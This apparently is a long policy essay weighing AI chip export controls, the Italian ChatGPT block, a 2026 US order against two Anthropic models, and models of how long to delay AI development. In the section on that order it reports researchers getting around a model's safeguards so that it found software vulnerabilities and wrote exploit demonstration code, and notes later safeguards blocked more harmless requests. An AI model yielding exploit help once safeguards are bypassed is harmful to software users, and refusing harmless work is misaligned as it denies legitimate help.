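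The result has some weaknesses. When Liu and colleagues paired each affected firm with a very similar unaffected one, the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant, although the rise in patents was. They identified the domestic suppliers from 2014 tax invoices, seven years after the rule, so the group may include firms that became suppliers because they had invented a substitute. The choice of the 18 dropped categories was also not random, because BIS considered how useful each product was to a military, how much of it the United States exported and whether other countries sold it.

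The 59 remaining categories may therefore have included the goods the Chinese government most wanted made at home. In 2006 it had begun a fifteen-year programme to promote domestic technology, with advanced chips among its priorities. The study finds that innovation in the two groups of firms followed similar paths before 2007, but that comparison would hardly detect the effect of a programme that started at almost the same time as the rule.

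Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in the World Bank working paper *Technological Decoupling?*, found the opposite for a different restriction, the US Entity List. The list names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive specified American goods and technology. The researchers found 182 listed Chinese firms in patent records, and their main estimate compares those added between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted Chinese firms in the same sectors that had similar patent histories. After a firm was listed, its patent applications fell by 9.9 percent relative to the comparison firms, or by 14.0 percent when frequently cited patents count for more.

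| | Liu and colleagues | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the US restricted | Certain goods, for any Chinese buyer that might pass them to the military | Specified goods and technology, for named firms |
| Which firms | Manufacturers that had imported specialised goods | Firms that already patented heavily |
| When | From 2007 | Firms listed from 2013 to 2019 |
| Patents counted | Chinese applications, including "utility models", a lesser kind that is easier to get | Full invention patents only, filed anywhere |
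| Change in patent applications | +41.3% | −9.9% |

The World Bank paper contains the most convincing explanation for the difference. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with inventors in the United States. Listing a firm makes American researchers and companies reluctant to work with it, so it loses knowledge as well as goods. Firms without American partners did not patent less after being listed, and by some of the paper's measures they patented more. The manufacturers Liu and colleagues studied lost equipment and components but probably had few American co-inventors to lose.

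Timing may also matter, because the manufacturers' response grew over several years and many firms on the Entity List had less time to adapt. But the listed firms' high-technology patenting fell further two years after listing, so there is no sign that they were about to recover. Patents are also an imperfect measure of innovation. A company that can no longer sell abroad has less reason to apply for foreign patents, even if its engineers invent as much as before. Liu and colleagues counted utility models, which often protect small improvements, but found a similar increase when they counted only invention patents that the Chinese patent office later granted.

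Cao and colleagues also found that, among Chinese firms outside the list, those whose technologies feed into the restricted fields patented slightly more, while those that build on the restricted fields patented less. So both studies suggest that controls encourage Chinese firms to invent substitutes for what they can no longer buy. Whether a country innovates more overall depends on how much the firms that lose access suffer, and neither study measures that for China as a whole.

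### Do these results apply to AI chips?

The World Bank study covers more recent restrictions on more advanced firms, including Huawei, the telecommunications company that joined the list in 2019 and is now China's leading designer of AI chips. But the study also finds that the firms with the most patents lost less than others, so the average decline is probably a poor guide to what happened at Huawei.

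The 2007 study shows the pressure to replace foreign goods, but replacing an AI chip is much harder than replacing most of what those firms imported. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and they depend on machines that China can't buy. In 2007 a Chinese firm developing a substitute could usually still import the tools to make it. Since 2022 the United States and its allies have controlled exports of many chipmaking tools as well as chips.

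More patents also don't necessarily mean more products. In the 2007 study, the affected firms patented more, but their sales fell by 3.4 percent and their capital by 5.7 percent. Liu and colleagues don't claim that export controls fail overall, and they leave open whether the patents led to lasting gains in productivity.

### How many chips China makes, smuggles and rents

Chip production figures are more direct evidence. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimated in September 2026 that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips that year, almost twice as many as in 2025, and that Nvidia would sell 5.9 million far more powerful ones. Epoch AI converts both totals into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) that could do the same number of calculations. By this measure, Huawei would produce 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, so Huawei's output would be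 less than 4 percent of Nvidia's.

Even that output depends on foreign parts. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 contained processors from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled these parts, and Epoch AI assumes it will use up the stockpile in 2026. The scarcest component is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made versions, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028. Controls on chipmaking machines also limit Chinese-made processors, and Epoch AI expects Chinese factories to remain about half as good as TSMC at packing transistors onto a chip until the end of the decade.

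Huawei has probably gained from the controls as a business. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that the company expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, and that Nvidia's chief executive put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at zero. A policy can therefore help a Chinese company while leaving China with fewer chips. Suppose Chinese firms would have bought a tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output without controls. (The share is invented, and the real one might well have been higher.) They would have received 2.3 million H100-equivalents, 2.6 times Huawei's entire production. The controls would have had to create far more Chinese production than now exists to make up for that.

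Smuggling offsets part of the controls' effect. Epoch AI's median estimate in *Diversion and resale* (2026) is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of the country's total AI computing power. Epoch AI combined two estimates, one based on chips that went missing from legal supply chains and the other on what resellers in China offered for sale. Public allegations alone account for almost 300,000. The range for the total is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how many schemes remain undiscovered. Epoch AI thinks investigators and journalists have found between 10 and 80 percent of the diverted chips.

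Other evidence suggests large-scale smuggling. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that about 140,000 chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Epoch AI notes in *Geopolitics of AI* that the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

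These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which were legal to use until the November rule. The rule is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect.

Even with the smuggled chips, China has much less computing power than the United States. Epoch AI calculates from customs records that 72 percent of the AI computing power produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China made itself. The brokerage Bernstein similarly estimated that China had 14 percent as much AI computing power as the United States in 2025, according to World Journal's *華為逆襲 今年AI晶片出貨將倍增* (2026). China's share of the computing power that companies own appears to have fallen. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts it at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips.

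So the first two steps of the argument for controls seem to have worked reasonably well, despite the smuggling.

### The gap between Chinese and American models

The effect on AI systems is much less clear. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests, Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. Epoch AI also found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so this is a rough guide to the gap between the countries, although Chinese companies also have closed models.

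Stanford University's 2026 AI Index gives a different impression, putting the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). Both findings can be true, because a difference of a few percent can represent several months of progress when the leading models' scores are close together.

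Surprisingly, China is only months behind with about a seventh of the computing power. Chinese developers may spend a larger part of their computing power on a few leading models. They can learn from American research and from the answers of American models, and copying a method usually takes fewer resources than discovering it. They have also made their systems more efficient. A team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, argues in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) that the scarcity of chips probably encouraged many of these improvements. But American developers also had strong reasons to cut costs, and the team shows only that the improvements happened in the same period as the controls.

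Nobody knows how far Chinese AI developers would be behind American ones without the controls. They might have caught up completely, or they might still be a few months behind. There is some evidence that the chip shortage matters. World Journal reports that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, told investors that Chinese chips were only two years behind American ones, and that the one real problem from 2026 to 2028 would be producing enough of them. He expected the shortage to ease considerably after about five years. He was reassuring investors, so he had little reason to exaggerate the shortage.

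Less computing power also means fewer users and fewer AI agents working at once, which a comparison of the best models does not measure. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says China still faces "stubborn compute bottlenecks" when it runs its models. This may matter more than a gap of a few months between the best models if the danger comes from large numbers of agents rather than from a single very capable system.

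The size of their lead also affects how long American companies could pause before being overtaken. In the model discussed earlier, a developer with a six-month lead could pause for about a year. If the controls added two or three months to the lead, they would allow a longer pause, but the evidence isn't enough to establish that they added any.

### How think tanks interpret the record

Supporters of the controls emphasise how few chips China can make. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed that Huawei would make more chips than the highest public estimates, and still projected that it would produce about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The Institute for Progress argues that selling China more American chips would not slow Huawei much, because Huawei can't meet demand anyway and the Chinese government will reserve part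 of the market for domestic suppliers whatever Washington does. The Center for a New American Security also supports the controls but thinks smuggling has seriously undermined them and wants stronger enforcement.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) takes the opposite view in *Backfire* (2025), using Huawei's history to argue that the controls helped the company and hurt American firms. ITIF lists technology companies among its financial supporters, and some of them want to sell more to China. Hugging Face also has an interest, because Chinese models are among the most popular on its site. CNAS and the Institute for Progress, which support the controls, have received grants from Open Philanthropy, a foundation worried about dangerous AI. These interests and funding sources don't show that an argument is wrong, but they are a good reason to check the figures against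 other sources.

Much of the disagreement is about what China would have done without the controls. If it would have replaced Nvidia's chips anyway, the controls denied it computing power in the meantime and did little else. The controls may have created a competitor, though, if Chinese companies would otherwise have gone on buying from Nvidia for decades. China was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022, which supports the first view. But Chinese cloud companies still bought mostly from Nvidia until the controls and pressure from Beijing drove them away.

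The effects of relaxing the controls are also hard to interpret. World Journal, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that selling China Nvidia's "fourth best" product would keep it dependent on American technology. Senior Chinese officials found this insulting. Regulators privately told companies to stop buying Nvidia chips, and a deputy prime minister called those who refused to use domestic chips traitors. Lifting an export control may therefore not bring back former customers. But China might have tried to end its dependence at about this time anyway.

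### What American suppliers lost

The best study of costs to American companies is *The Anatomy of Export Controls* (2024), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics. It examines American companies whose Chinese customers the US government had put on its export control lists. In the twenty days after a listing, these suppliers' share prices fell by an average of 2.5 percent more than general market movements would explain, a total loss of $130 billion in market value. Their revenue, profits, bank borrowing and employment also fell, but their investment did not.

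The $130 billion is the loss investors expected, and suppliers may have actually lost more or less. It covers controls on Chinese companies in general, many of them in telecommunications and transport, so it is weak evidence about AI chips specifically. Nvidia sold China almost $18 billion of H20 chips before the April 2025 restriction, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia has probably made up for some of the lost sales, because demand elsewhere has been so strong that it can sell nearly every advanced chip it can get made.

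In the three years after the controls, the suppliers did not replace their lost customers with new ones in America or friendly countries. They also cut ties with Chinese companies that were not on any list, and became 50 to 75 percent more likely to end a relationship with any customer in China, perhaps because they feared new controls or feared that the goods would be passed on. The suppliers are targets of the measure, but their workers who lost jobs and the unlisted Chinese customers are third parties. The fall in market value does not include the customers' losses.

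### What Chinese users paid

Chinese buyers of smuggled chips can pay 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. Legal alternatives have also become more expensive, with the price of Huawei's newest chip reportedly rising by about 20 percent after DeepSeek released a model designed to run on it. BIS (2026) confirmed in May that exporters still need a licence to sell advanced chips to companies with a Chinese parent, wherever those companies are located.

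It is hard to tell how much of this burden falls on people unconnected to the Chinese military. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. Most of these buyers have ties to the government and the defence industry, but universities with defence laboratories also have medical researchers and students. No study has measured how much research or medical care Chinese institutions have lost because of the controls, or how much more Chinese consumers pay for AI services.

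The November rule exempts one large civilian use, the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies run. It has no similar exemption for hospitals or universities, although few of them would rent enough computing power to reach the limit.

### What third countries paid

The Diffusion Rule would have burdened most of the world. Besides capping imports, it set conditions on how other countries could build data centres. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) explains that cloud companies that wanted an easier licence had to submit a plan to limit Chinese equipment in their facilities and supply chains. Because BIS never enforced the rule, the burden was mostly limited to four months of planning around it. Nobody seems to have estimated what that cost.

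The rule that replaced it applies to fewer countries but has taken effect. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and, separately, the United Arab Emirates. American companies that operate data centres in the first five countries are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. HeadTopics' *Singapore Assesses Impact of New US AI Chip Export Rules* describes the likely result in Singapore as a two-tier market, in which local operators need a licence and Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli chip designers without prior approval, because Israel is not on the list of countries whose companies can qualify as authorised designers.

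To comply, data centres around the world also have to find out who ultimately owns their customers, and those already serving restricted companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. BIS argues that smuggling and renting made the stricter rules necessary, and the evidence about Malaysia partly supports this. But the rules burden honest operators as well as those that broke the law.

Whether these countries have lost out overall depends on what they are compared with. Some Southeast Asian data centres grew by renting chips to Chinese companies that could not import them. Without American controls, those companies might have kept the chips in China, leaving the data centres with less business. A Malaysian operator that loses its Chinese customers is worse off than it was in October 2026, but not necessarily worse off than if the controls had never existed. A small Indonesian company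 that served only local customers gained nothing from the earlier rules and now needs a licence to buy the same chips.

China's retaliation spread the costs further. Since 2023 it has restricted exports of gallium and germanium, metals that chipmakers use, and later of antimony and graphite. In October 2025, just after the United States extended its own restrictions to companies affiliated with listed firms, China announced much broader controls on rare earths, metals needed for magnets in cars, wind turbines and electronics. In November 2025 the United States suspended that extension for a year, and in return China agreed to suspend the new rare-earth controls and to license exports of the other materials, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). A European car maker that ran short of magnets would have paid for a dispute it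 had no part in, although it is debatable how much of that cost to attribute to Washington's controls and how much to Beijing's response.

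## What happens when people lose access to an AI system?

Chip controls act slowly and through many steps, so their effect on Chinese AI is hard to measure. When a government cuts off people who already use an AI system, the change comes overnight, and researchers can compare them with people who kept access. Economists call this a natural experiment. The two best-studied cases are Italy's block of ChatGPT in 2023 and an American order against two Anthropic models in June 2026.

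### Italy blocks ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data. According to ITPro's *Italy’s ChatGPT ban branded an “overreaction” by experts*, the regulator said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much data to train the system and that ChatGPT did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, responded to the regulator's concerns, and restored access on 28 April.

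ChatGPT was four months old when Italy blocked it in 2023. Some Italian programmers complained that they had lost an essential tool, but people mostly used it to ask questions and get snippets of code. By the end of March 2026, one public dataset held 7.7 million code changes submitted by AI agents. The Italian studies are therefore out of date, and a similar block today would probably do more harm.

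David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky of Monash University finished a first study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), before the block ended. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, keeps public records of what each account does and when. Kreitmeir and Raschky used these records to compare about 1,800 users in Italy with 6,400 in Austria and France. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a release (a finished version of a program that others can download) fell by about half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered.

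The drop is small in absolute terms because releases are rare. The chance of one on any given day fell from roughly 2.4 percent to 1.2 percent. Three broader measures of activity did not change significantly, and neither did any measure among users without an affiliation. With so many comparisons, a single significant result could be luck.

Their evidence on evasion is stronger. The simplest way round the block was a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day, Italian Google searches about VPNs were 52 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than the pattern in other EU countries predicted. The gap averaged 21 points over the week. Italian use of the unlisted entry points to Tor, a network that hides where its users are, also rose by about 9 percent. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that programmers produced less for two days because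 they were busy getting round the block.

### Did beginners gain or lose?

A year later, the same economists replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), and reached a different conclusion. They studied more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison group, and compared the four working days from 3 April with the same days of the previous week. Overall output did not change, except that Italians closed fewer issues (bug reports or requests for improvements).

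Less experienced users, meaning those who had joined GitHub since 2017, did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky think beginners had been wasting time on answers they didn't recognise as wrong. They cite a test in which 52 percent of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were incorrect and people overlooked the errors 39 percent of the time. They acknowledge that ChatGPT may instead have been a distraction.

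In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) found the reverse. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the block, four weeks during it and four weeks after. Italian users' output fell by 6.4 percent during the block. Among the newest quarter of users, it fell by 15.2 percent and had not fully recovered four weeks after access returned. More experienced users' output did not change significantly.

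| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | About 8,200 | More than 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Compared with Italy | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Time during the block | Up to 11 April | Four working days | Four weeks |
| Overall output | Releases halved for two days, other measures unchanged | No significant change | Down 6.4% |
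| Beginners | Not the main focus | Did better | Down 15.2% |

Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to time, arguing that four days are too short to capture a cycle of designing, coding and testing. That can't be the whole explanation, because they report similar losses in the first week of the block alone. The two teams also measured different things. Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether a user did anything productive on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much each user did in a week. A beginner could therefore have worked on more days and still produced less.

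The 6.4 percent figure also depends on the baseline. Italian output was already falling slightly relative to the other countries before the block, though not by a statistically significant amount. If the baseline is only the last four weeks before the block, a rough average of the published weekly figures gives a loss of about 4 percent.

Some "blocked" users still had ChatGPT through VPNs, so the harm from losing it would be larger than any of these estimates. Bonabi and colleagues argue that few people would have set up a VPN in the first week, when the study already finds the full effect. But the jump in VPN searches on the first working day suggests that many people didn't wait.

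Overall, the block seems to have cost Italian programmers a few percent of their output, and the effect on beginners is unresolved.

### Analysts and investors

Financial analysts may have found the block harder to avoid, since many companies prohibit VPNs on their computers. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same Italian companies. The comparison is a good one because news about a company reaches both groups. The Italian analysts used AI less during the block, according to software that detects AI-written text. They also issued fewer earnings forecasts relative to the foreign analysts, and the decline was greater among those whose earlier reports had looked AI-written. Forecasts also became less accurate.

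The gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell Italian shares also widened, which usually means traders are less sure what a share is worth. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, an earlier version of the paper by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, found that the gap widened most for companies with few large investors and few analysts. Small shareholders in little-known companies therefore paid part of the cost of a privacy decision, whether or not they had ever used ChatGPT.

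The same research also produced a much larger estimate, that Italian companies more exposed to generative AI underperformed on the stock market by about 8.7 percent during the block, according to the investment firm Mirova's summary, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*. Losing a four-month-old tool for four weeks can hardly have destroyed that much value. Investors may have feared a long ban or stricter rules, or the estimate may reflect other differences between the companies.

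Savat (2023) reported in *A cautionary tale* that Bertomeu criticised the regulator for acting without consulting the people affected or elected officials. Bertomeu wants regulators to weigh costs against benefits before acting. But his own research and the studies of programmers cover only the costs, not the value of whatever privacy Italians gained from the block and from OpenAI's response to it.

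### The order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to find and fix weaknesses in software.

Three days later, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive ordering it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter did not give details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known American use of export controls against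 a particular leading AI model.

The order did not exclude Americans, but they lost the models too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Like the 2007 rule on goods for China's military, the order was hard to apply precisely, so its effects went well beyond its wording.

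The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards, prompting it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, so others could check it.

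On 26 June the Commerce Department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, and its spokesman told Fortune (2026) that the department had protected both security and American leadership in AI. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was back the next day, 19 days after the order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in the same period OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners at Washington's request.

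### What users and foreign governments lost

Most Fable 5 users could switch to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, studied how much this hurt programmers. Anthropic's coding tool can note on a pull request (a proposed change to a program) which model helped write it. Hua used these notes to compare 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

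| | Fable 5's first three days | During the suspension | Two weeks after its return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 297 developers' pull requests that named Fable 5 | 82.3% | 0.9% | 26.9% |

The developers' work hardly changed. The share of their pull requests that became part of a project within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 than without it, with a margin of error from −1.4 to +4.3. They opened about 5.0 pull requests a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before Fable 5 came out and 5.2 after it returned.

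This result is reassuring about a brief loss of the newest model, but it doesn't show that people could easily do without AI, because these developers still had a very good substitute and had used Fable 5 for only three days. The acceptance rate is also a blunt measure of code quality. Projects already accepted about 93 percent of these developers' changes before Fable 5 existed, and in a sample that Hua examined, developers had approved their own changes 95 percent of the time, so worse code could have been accepted just as easily.

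After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic restricted how much subscribers could use it and charged extra from 8 July, and new safeguards blocked more harmless programming requests than before. The 26.9 percent could reflect these changes, users not missing the model much, or both, and Hua's data can't separate these explanations.

Hua suspects that programmers mostly give AI agents tasks that the older model could already do. If so, the loss fell mainly on people with harder tasks. These probably include defenders who needed Mythos 5 to find weaknesses that other models miss, but nobody has measured what they lost.

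Foreign governments lost access to Mythos 5 and the chance to examine it. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the European Union access in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the order took it away within days. The order also shut out cyber defenders in allied countries and AI safety institutes outside the United States. The first step of the reversal restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations, and when the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the US government on access for its foreign partners.

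Chatham House argues that excluding foreign safety institutes leaves everyone with less evidence about what the models can do. An order meant to improve security could weaken it in this way, although three weeks may be too short for that to matter. The longer-lasting harm may be that allies now know they can lose access overnight. Businesses face the same problem, and Greenberg Traurig advised them to trace every internal tool that might call a restricted model and to find out which of their staff are foreign nationals.

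### What the order may have prevented

The most visible result is a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to new models and to quickly report serious ways around its safeguards. According to Cybersecurity News (2026), the Commerce Department cited such commitments when it lifted the controls, and it reserved the right to reimpose them.

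Anthropic would probably have fixed the flaw without the order, though perhaps more slowly. It says its promises build partly on nearly two years of earlier cooperation. If Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right, an attacker who wanted to use this technique could have got the same help elsewhere throughout the 19 days.

But officials had just learned that the safeguards on a very capable model had a flaw, and they may not have known how serious it was. If somebody had soon found a worse one, the suspension would have looked wise. Any attacks that the suspension of Fable 5 prevented in those weeks would have left no trace, so its benefit could be zero or substantial, and nothing published so far shows which. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it objected that a narrow flaw did not justify a recall and that the government had not followed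 a transparent legal process.

### From a few weeks to a lasting ban

A brief withdrawal can overstate or understate the effects of a long one. Some of the disruption comes from surprise, as people look for substitutes and rearrange their work, and would fade under a lasting ban. But if Italian programmers had just postponed their work, their output should have risen above normal once ChatGPT returned. Bonabi and colleagues found that it only went back to about its earlier level, so the lost work was apparently never made up.

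Other harms would grow with time. During the block, Italian programmers took up new programming languages 8.4 percent less often than the comparison group. The estimate is statistically weak, but if it is right, a ban of several years would leave people with fewer skills as well as less finished work. They might also learn more without help. Bonabi and colleagues cite an experiment in which learners who had practised with an AI system did worse in a later exam without it than those who had never had it.

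### Schools and therapy

That possibility is one of the best arguments for keeping AI out of schools. Education Week reported in September 2026 that New York City had announced a ban on students' use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and that Los Angeles had announced a moratorium for all students. The bans are too recent to show whether students learn more. New York's high schools are exempt, which allows a comparison, although teenagers and younger children differ in many other ways. Students can also still use chatbots at home, so a school ban may change where they use AI more than how much they use it.

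Nevada and Illinois have passed laws that limit the use of AI in therapy and forbid presenting chatbots as licensed providers. In the Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI*, the economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye argues that the laws are worded so broadly that they may discourage useful tools, such as those that direct people in a crisis to help. He also expects the laws to drive people to unsupervised products, and to protect established therapists from competition while hurting poorer patients who might prefer some help to none.

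Laye offers no measurements. The Italian searches for VPNs make his prediction about evasion plausible, and here people wouldn't need a VPN, because they can describe their problems to an ordinary chatbot. But a person who believes that a chatbot is a licensed therapist may trust bad advice or put off seeing a real one, and the laws could prevent some of that. Their net effect depends largely on whether people who would have used an AI therapist now talk to a general chatbot, see a human therapist, or go without help.

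## How long a delay in AI development is worth its cost?

A worldwide delay in AI development would leave no country without a delay to compare against, so researchers have used mathematical models to work out how long a delay should be. Their answers range from no delay to several decades, mostly because they differ on whose lives to count and what to expect from AI.

### Launching now or never

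Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day. He thinks a superintelligence that did what people intended could cure diseases and reverse ageing, so never building it isn't safe for people alive today either.

His first model has two options, launching a superintelligent system at once or never launching one. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that everyone's yearly chance of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent, which implies a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. Launching raises average life expectancy if the probability of failure, *x*, satisfies

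(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means any *x* below 97 percent.

The general condition also allows life to become better as well as longer. Someone with a constant yearly chance *m* of dying lives another 1/*m* years on average. Write *m*₀ for the death rate before launch and *m*₁ for the rate after a successful one, and give a year of life a quality weight of *q*₀ before and *q*₁ after. Launching at once beats never launching if

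*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀).

If success added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 instead of 40, the limit would be 33 percent. If all 60 years were also twice as good, the limit would be 67 percent.

The condition is only about average life expectancy, and few people would accept every gamble that meets it. For example, a coin flip between doubling a person's remaining life and killing them immediately leaves their average life expectancy unchanged, but Bostrom expects most people to refuse it, even with a small bonus added.

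### Adding time

A government can also launch later, after more safety research. In the simplest version of this choice, all that matters is the chance that a person alive today survives until a successful launch. Suppose that safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe at a constant rate *s*, that people die of other causes at rate *m*, and that the years before launch are few enough to ignore compared with those after it.

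Waiting slightly longer has a cost and a benefit. A fraction *m* of people die who would otherwise have had a chance of (1 − risk) of a very long life. Meanwhile the risk falls by *s* × risk. It is worth waiting as long as the second amount is larger, and the two are equal when

risk = *m* / (*m* + *s*).

If *m* is 0.025 (one death a year for every 40 people, which matches 40 years of remaining life) and *s* is 0.25 (the risk falls by about 22 percent a year), the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 0.025 / 0.275, or 9.1 percent. A risk that starts at 20 percent takes ln(0.2 / 0.091) / 0.25, or 3.2 years, to fall that far. During the wait, 7.6 percent of people die of other causes, but a person's overall chance of reaching the long life rises from 80 to 84 percent.

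The table repeats the calculation for other speeds of safety progress.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if the risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 83% | None | None |
| 5% | 33% | None | 17.5 years |
| 22% | 9.1% | 3.2 years | 8.7 years |
| 63% | 2.4% | 2.1 years | 3.5 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 0.7 years | 1.0 years |

The best delay is short when research reduces the risk either very slowly or very quickly. Slow research means people die while waiting and gain almost nothing for it, while fast research achieves most of its risk reduction within months. Long delays make sense only in between, and mainly when the starting risk is high. Bostrom finds the same pattern in his fuller model, where most of the best delays are under ten years. The exception is when the starting risk is extremely high and research hardly reduces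 it, in which case it is best never to launch.

Assuming a constant death rate overstates the harm of short delays. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent of the world's population, less than a third of the 2.5 percent in the formula. A rate of 2.5 percent gives the right average lifetime but spreads deaths evenly over time, while most people now alive will die several decades from now. With the actual death rate, which would rise slowly as today's population aged, the best wait in the example is about seven years instead of three, and the risk at launch is about 3.5 percent.

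### How the other assumptions change the wait

Bostrom's full formula also counts the years people live before launch. This changes the best launch risk to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *s*), which makes little difference in the basic case. The waits below come from his formulas under different assumptions, always with a starting risk of 20 percent and *s* = 0.25.

| Assumptions | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait |
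|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years of life after a successful launch | 8.8% | 3.3 years |
| Only 60 years of life after a successful launch | 3.0% | 7.5 years |
| 1,400 years, future years discounted by 3% a year | 8.0% | 3.7 years |
| The same discounting, and life becomes twice as good | 13.0% | 1.7 years |
| The same discounting, and life becomes ten times as good | 17.0% | 0.6 years |

Discounting means counting a year of life for less the further away it is. On its own, it favors a longer wait, because it shrinks the value of the distant centuries that a successful launch would add more than the value of the next few decades, which a failed launch would take away. If life after launch would be much better, discounting has the opposite effect, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon. This effect levels off as the improvement grows. At this discount rate, launching at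 once is never best if the risk is above 18 percent, however good life afterwards would be.

People may also value their thousandth year of life less than their fiftieth. With a typical estimate from health economics of how quickly extra years lose value, the 1.7-year wait in the table becomes nearly three years.

The second row shows how much depends on medicine. The model assumes that a successful launch brings radical life extension to everyone, more or less immediately. Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative, because superintelligence could also prevent accidents and infections, and he notes that even a gain of 20 years can justify a considerable risk. In this example, though, a smaller gain more than doubles the wait. He also accepts that if doctors could slow ageing without superintelligence, the best launch date would be considerably later. If people became confident that age-related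 decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, for instance, fifty years of safety research would mean losing about as many lives as less than ten years does now. He treats this as a variation and doesn't estimate how likely it is. Anyone who expects ordinary medical research, or AI systems well short of superintelligence, to extend lives substantially in the next few decades should therefore want a longer delay than his main results suggest.

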